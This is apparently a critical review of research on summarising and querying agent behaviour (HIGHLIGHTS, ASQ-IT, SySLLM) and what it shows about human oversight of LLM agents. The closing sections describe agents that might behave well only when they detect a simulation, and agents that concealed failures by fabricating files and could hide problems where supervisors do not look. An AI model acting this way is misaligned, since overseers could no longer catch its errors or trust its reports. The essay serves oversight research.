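In the first user study, Amitai and colleagues tested whether laypeople could handle such queries. They recruited 40 people online, trained them for about ten minutes, and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. Participants matched a video to the query that could have produced it, a description to a query, and a query to a description. There were two questions of each type, each with four options. About 90% of answers were correct on four of the six questions, and participants did better than chance on all six. Nearly all the errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from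 ignoring the constraint.

People with no training in logic could thus understand the queries. But they picked answers from a list, which is easier than composing a query to find something out. When asked what was missing, they mostly wanted to specify speed and distance and to see the car deal with emergencies such as obstacles or braking vehicles, which the menus didn't allow.

### Looking for a planted fault

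The second study compared ASQ-IT with HIGHLIGHTS on a debugging task. The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five could page through 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Each thought aloud while working alongside the first author for about 45 minutes.

Amitai and colleagues created each fault by joining two driving policies. The car drove normally until a trigger occurred, and then the second policy took over. In one car, the second policy headed for the top lane. In the other, it tried to hit other vehicles, and it took over when the car was in lane 2 with another car alongside, just below it on the screen.

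Participants knew from the start that there was a trigger to find. For the first car, they chose the trigger from four options and described how the behavior changed. For the second, they learned what the fault was, watched two videos of it, proposed possible triggers and then used their system to check these.

All eight ASQ-IT users found the first trigger, mostly by querying the options one after another. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for relevant clips to appear, and relied largely on whichever trigger they had seen most often. The result for the second car was less clear. Users got the full score of 3 for naming exactly the right trigger and 1 for naming part of it.

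| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| People with exactly the right final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of videos watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

Amitai and colleagues see "a clear advantage" for ASQ-IT, but the study had too few participants to establish one. If the two systems were equally good, at least four of the five correct answers would fall in the ASQ-IT group by chance about 31% of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS group also began with better guesses. Four of its five members included the right trigger in their first lists, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. Part of the HIGHLIGHTS group's later decline comes from the scoring, which gave 2 points for a first list that included the right trigger but allowed only one final answer.

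How people worked is more informative than their scores. Three HIGHLIGHTS users gave up the right trigger for a vaguer one, and one complained that the clips made it "hard to refute hypotheses." Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first ideas, and four of them improved. One first thought the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, and reached the right answer after nine queries and 72 videos. The best argument for letting people make queries is that they can't search a fixed set of clips for the case that would prove a theory wrong.

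The test favored ASQ-IT in one respect, because users could select the trigger, "lane 2" plus "above", directly from the menus. If the trigger had depended on speed, as that participant first suspected, nobody could have queried for it. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that they used one environment, few participants and no laypeople in this study, and that the experimenter's presence probably had an effect.

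The study supports only the claim that people who know an agent has a fault can use ASQ-IT to search for what triggers it, provided the menus can describe the trigger. Participants were not asked to decide whether an agent had a fault, and the study included no sound agent that they might have wrongly judged faulty. Amitai and colleagues suggest that users might start with HIGHLIGHTS for a general picture and then use ASQ-IT to follow up on whatever looks odd. They have not tested that combination, and it would still depend on the HIGHLIGHTS summary containing something odd.

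## What the user studies can show about overseeing advanced AI agents

The agents in Amir's experiments play small games or drive simulated cars. Many newer agents run on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, and do jobs such as writing software or booking flights. Their users often have to supervise them, approving actions and catching mistakes. It is unclear how much we can learn about this kind of supervision from a study that uses Pacman.

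### What Amir has said about oversight

Amir has discussed human control of agents since the 2018 position paper, which raised the question of how much autonomy to grant them. Menkes and colleagues give the fullest treatment in their takeover study, where they turn the question into a formal problem. An agent follows a fixed policy, and at any step a person can stop it and act in its place for h steps, at a cost c. Leaving later takeovers aside, stepping in at state s pays when

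V_person(s) − c > V_agent(s),

where V_agent(s) is the total reward to expect if the agent carries on, and V_person(s) is the total if the person acts for h steps and then hands back control. Suppose a car would earn 6 points if left alone and 9 if the driver took over for a while. Taking over is worthwhile at a cost of 2 but not at a cost of 4. Drivers usually don't know the agent's policy, so they have to guess the 6, and a summary should improve that guess.

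Menkes and colleagues prefer summaries that people study in advance, because a driver may not have time to read an explanation and then decide whether to intervene. They also argue that these summaries can leave out some common behavior, such as a car repeatedly changing lanes on an empty road, which is bad driving but doesn't require anyone to take over.

The European Research Council funds this work through Amir's project Convey. *Helping humans understand AI agent behaviour*, the project's entry in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, gives two examples of what people need to know. A driver has to anticipate when an autonomous car will fail and hand over control, and a clinician has to judge whether an agent's treatment plan fits the patient's preferences.

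The project's progress report to June 2025, CORDIS's *Conveying Agent Behavior to People*, comes closest to discussing advanced AI. It predicts that agents will take on more tasks, and more complex ones, as language models improve, that explanation methods will therefore be "crucial", and that regulators will probably require them at some point. It adds that language models are harder to explain because they are complex and often proprietary. This forecast takes up a few sentences at the end of a report to a funder and includes no evidence that summaries help people oversee LLM agents.

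Amir has also studied language models, but *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) is about answers to multiple-choice questions. None of this work tests whether policy summaries help people supervise LLM agents, so any conclusion about that is an inference and can't be attributed to Amir.

### Whether more information improves performance

The early papers predicted that people who understand an agent will work with it better. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested a related idea in a game for one person and one agent. The person plays a worker who walks to one of several numbered stations. The agent, called the fetcher, must infer the station from the worker's movements, collect the right tool and bring it there. Taking fewer steps improves the score.

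The fetcher keeps a probability for each station. When the worker moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and then rescales. It commits to a station once its probability passes 0.95. If two stations each have a probability of 0.5, one step away from the first cuts its probability to 0.025, and rescaling raises the second's to 0.952. A good player therefore picks a route that reveals the goal early.

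One group of participants saw no information about the fetcher's beliefs, another always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, and a third could call up that information with a button. Everyone played four scenarios three times each. Among the 279 people who remained after exclusions, Amitai and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in performance (p = 0.965), time taken (p = 0.928) or satisfaction (p = 0.11). These results can't prove that the display was useless, but a moderate effect on performance would probably have shown up if the groups were about equal in size (some 93 people each).

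Amitai and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have overloaded people. Their workload questionnaire also showed no significant difference (p = 0.235), so their explanation depends on brief spikes of effort that an average would miss. Another possible explanation is that players could already see most of what they needed from how the fetcher moved.

The paper's title nevertheless says that sharing beliefs "boosts collaboration perception". This claim rests on participants' open-ended answers. Amitai and colleagues asked ChatGPT to find themes in the answers and differences between the groups, and the first author then checked the output. The resulting percentages often count different things in different groups. For example, 40% of people without the display stressed signaling early, 45% of those who always had it tried to save the fetcher steps, and 50% of those with the button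 used trial and error. These figures don't show which group felt it was collaborating better, and the satisfaction scores show no clear difference.

The study weakens the general assumption that understanding an agent better makes people better at working with it. It isn't direct evidence against policy summaries, because the display showed what the agent believed about its partner during play, whereas a summary shows beforehand how the agent behaves. In the policy-update study, where extra information did help, participants had to make a choice that depended on that information.

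Amitai and colleagues also list ways in which studies of explanations can fail.

| Source of failure | What can go wrong | What Amitai and colleagues did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Task design | Ambiguous instructions, unmotivated participants | Ran pilots, wrote a tutorial, tied pay to performance |
| Quality of the explanation | Too much information, irrelevant information, a poor interface | Kept the display concise and refined it in pilots |
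| Differences between people | Ability, personality, experience, trust in AI, a habit of deferring to machines | Collected background data and gave some people control over the display |
| Setting | Distractions at home, a task unlike real use | Nothing |
| Measurement | Invalid or inconsistent measures | Used standard questionnaires and scores |

### Whether explanations calibrate trust or only persuade

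A supervisor has to accept good work and catch bad work. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept everything helps them accept good work, but it also leads them to miss more of the bad. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments relevant to this problem.

In one study, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. Twenty-seven people worked on visual puzzles in which they had to infer a missing panel. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing an AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was about the same, 48.8%, after the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed after they saw the AI's answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the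 explanation.

Another experiment split 100 people into groups of 20 and gave most of them an AI that was wrong on four in ten puzzles. People who read an LLM's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. The difference in error correction across the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also used different AI models, so the errors may not have been equally easy to spot.

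Explanations did much better in the remaining experiment, in which 80 people answered verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw an LLM's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer, and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for the answer-only group, but still missed more than half. About two thirds of the gain in accuracy came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, and one third came from correcting its wrong ones. (Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, so one is probably a copying mistake.) Perhaps people can check a verbal argument more easily than a verbal description of a visual pattern.

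In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that an LLM's explanations made people rely more on its answers, both correct and incorrect (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). People relied less on incorrect answers when the LLM gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Those studies concern single answers. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people worked with an LLM agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and the researchers varied how far people took part in each stage. People who took part could repair flawed plans and fix errors along the way, but this did not calibrate their trust. The researchers suspect that plausible plans led people to trust the agent when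 it was wrong. Taking part was also mentally demanding, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and, in some tasks, made the plan worse.

A defender of Amir's approach could reply that these explanations and plans are texts that make a case for something, while a clip shows what the agent did and what happened next. Amir's work on language models gives this reply some support. In the study of multiple-choice answers, Admoni and colleagues estimated how strongly each word of a question influenced a model's answer and its later explanation of that answer. They then compared the two rankings of words, where a perfect match would give a correlation of 1. For the larger of two models, on one set of questions, the correlation averaged 0.18 with one method of estimating influence and 0.42 with another. The scores were nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so a poor match did not signal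 an error. Further training improved the match, but the improvement did not carry over from one method to the other.

Clips can also mislead. A person or an algorithm has to select them, and HIGHLIGHTS selects them using the agent's own estimates. In the Frogger study, a single memorable scene apparently made an expert agent look indecisive.

Amir's group has moved toward text. Admoni and colleagues compared SySLLM's written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS clips in a study with 192 participants, 75.5% of whom thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behavior. Participants' accuracy at picking out the agent that a summary described did not differ significantly between the formats for any of three agents. For one agent, which could see only nearby squares, participants who read the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate (p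 = 0.39).

One participant liked the text summary because it "explains why" the agent made odd turns. But the LLM that wrote it had only a log of what the agent saw, did and scored, so it could only infer the reasons. Experts rated the correctness of the points in the summaries at about 0.82 out of 1 on average, but all the experts who reviewed one agent rejected a claim that it often checked for walls. Admoni and colleagues propose attaching clips to each pattern the text describes, which would at least give readers something to check it against. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) concedes that as summaries become more abstract and fluent, they become harder to check against what the agent does.

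### Whether the methods transfer

HIGHLIGHTS requires a Q-value for every available action, and an LLM agent usually has no Q-values. Its actions are pieces of text, so there is no practical limit to how many are available. The model assigns probabilities to words, but these measure how likely a continuation is, not how much reward an action would bring.

Some of Amir's later methods avoid this problem. The summaries in the takeover study needed only recorded states and actions, and ASQ-IT also works from recordings. But both used a driving simulator with few possible actions and a structured description of every scene. An agent that edits files and searches the web has neither. SySLLM would be the easiest to adapt, because an LLM agent's log is already mostly text, but supervisors would then depend on one language model's account of another and face the risks of fluent text that Admoni describes.

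Length is another obstacle. People in a pilot for the takeover study found a summary of seven driving episodes too long, so Menkes and colleagues used five in the main study. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe what the supervisor of an LLM agent would have to follow: its written reasoning, the tools it picks, what it sends to them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other modules. The agent produces all this faster than anyone can review it. A short selection might catch a single drastic step, such as deleting a file, but it is less likely to reveal a mistake that someone can spot only by comparing the result with what the agent should have done.

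People who can check an agent's work themselves also miss such mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they did have. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A tool like ASQ-IT would let overseers ask for more evidence, but they would still need to know what to ask for.

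The participants and tasks in Amir's studies also differ from those in real supervision. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Amir's experiments are mostly controlled studies. Participants were usually laypeople who had just learned a simple game and had no other work to do while they judged the agent. Experts might get more from a summary, since they know which scenes should worry them. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

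Summaries are also reliable only if the agent behaves in use as it does in the recordings. That is a reasonable assumption for a Pacman program with a fixed policy, as long as the game stays the same. But a more capable agent might recognize that it is in a simulation and behave well only there. A summary of simulated runs would then show good behavior no matter how carefully an algorithm chose the clips. The studies with planted faults don't address this problem, because their recordings contained the faulty behavior.

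Mitchell and colleagues describe a related danger. Agents have concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources, and an agent that could predict what its supervisor won't inspect could hide its problems there. Such an agent would find recordings from real use harder to anticipate than a test, but they exist only after it has acted. A clinician who relied on them would lose one of the original attractions of summaries, the chance to study the agent before it treated anyone.

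### The attention and skill that oversight demands

Even a summary that worked well for an LLM agent would need an alert and competent viewer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents weakens the attention, critical thinking and expertise that people need to supervise them, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." They say that people stop reading what they approve when they have to approve one step after another, and lose the skill to judge work they no longer do themselves. Their position paper draws on decades of research on automation, early studies of AI use and developers' own accounts, but it doesn't test its proposals.

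They agree that better explanations would help but do not think they would be enough. People need the same weakened abilities to use an explanation, the explanation can itself be wrong or increase unwarranted trust, and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. Amir's approach partly addresses this, because people can study a summary beforehand, while they are fresh. But participants in the takeover study answered their questions right after watching, so the study doesn't show how much a driver would remember after a month of uneventful trips.

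Several of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals resemble Amir's. They treat an expert's attention as scarce and want interfaces to direct it to what matters, much as HIGHLIGHTS works within a fixed budget of clips. They would limit what an agent may do without approval, a decision that Amir hoped summaries would inform. They also want to teach supervisors what kinds of errors to expect, and a summary that includes failures could help. They would check agents' accounts of their work against the raw logs, and SySLLM's summaries would need the same check.

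Another proposal, from Mitchell and colleagues, is to plant known errors in an agent's output during ordinary work and see whether the supervisor notices. People who miss one would get a break, a change of task or more training. Amir's group planted faults in one-off experiments to compare explanation methods. Planting errors during work would be a useful addition to summaries, because people's confidence has often been a poor guide to whether they understood an agent.

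Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people record their own view before they see the AI's. Participants in Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle experiment did this, and it may have made them more reluctant to change their answers. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer went with 42% lower odds of switching when the AI disagreed. The AI was right about 76% of the time, and the experimenters had told participants so, but about 49% of participants' final answers were correct. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first made people more reluctant to switch.

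Other proposals have no counterpart in Amir's work: enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and a rule that nobody who benefits from an approval may give it. An employer would have to adopt these regardless of what explanations the agent provided.
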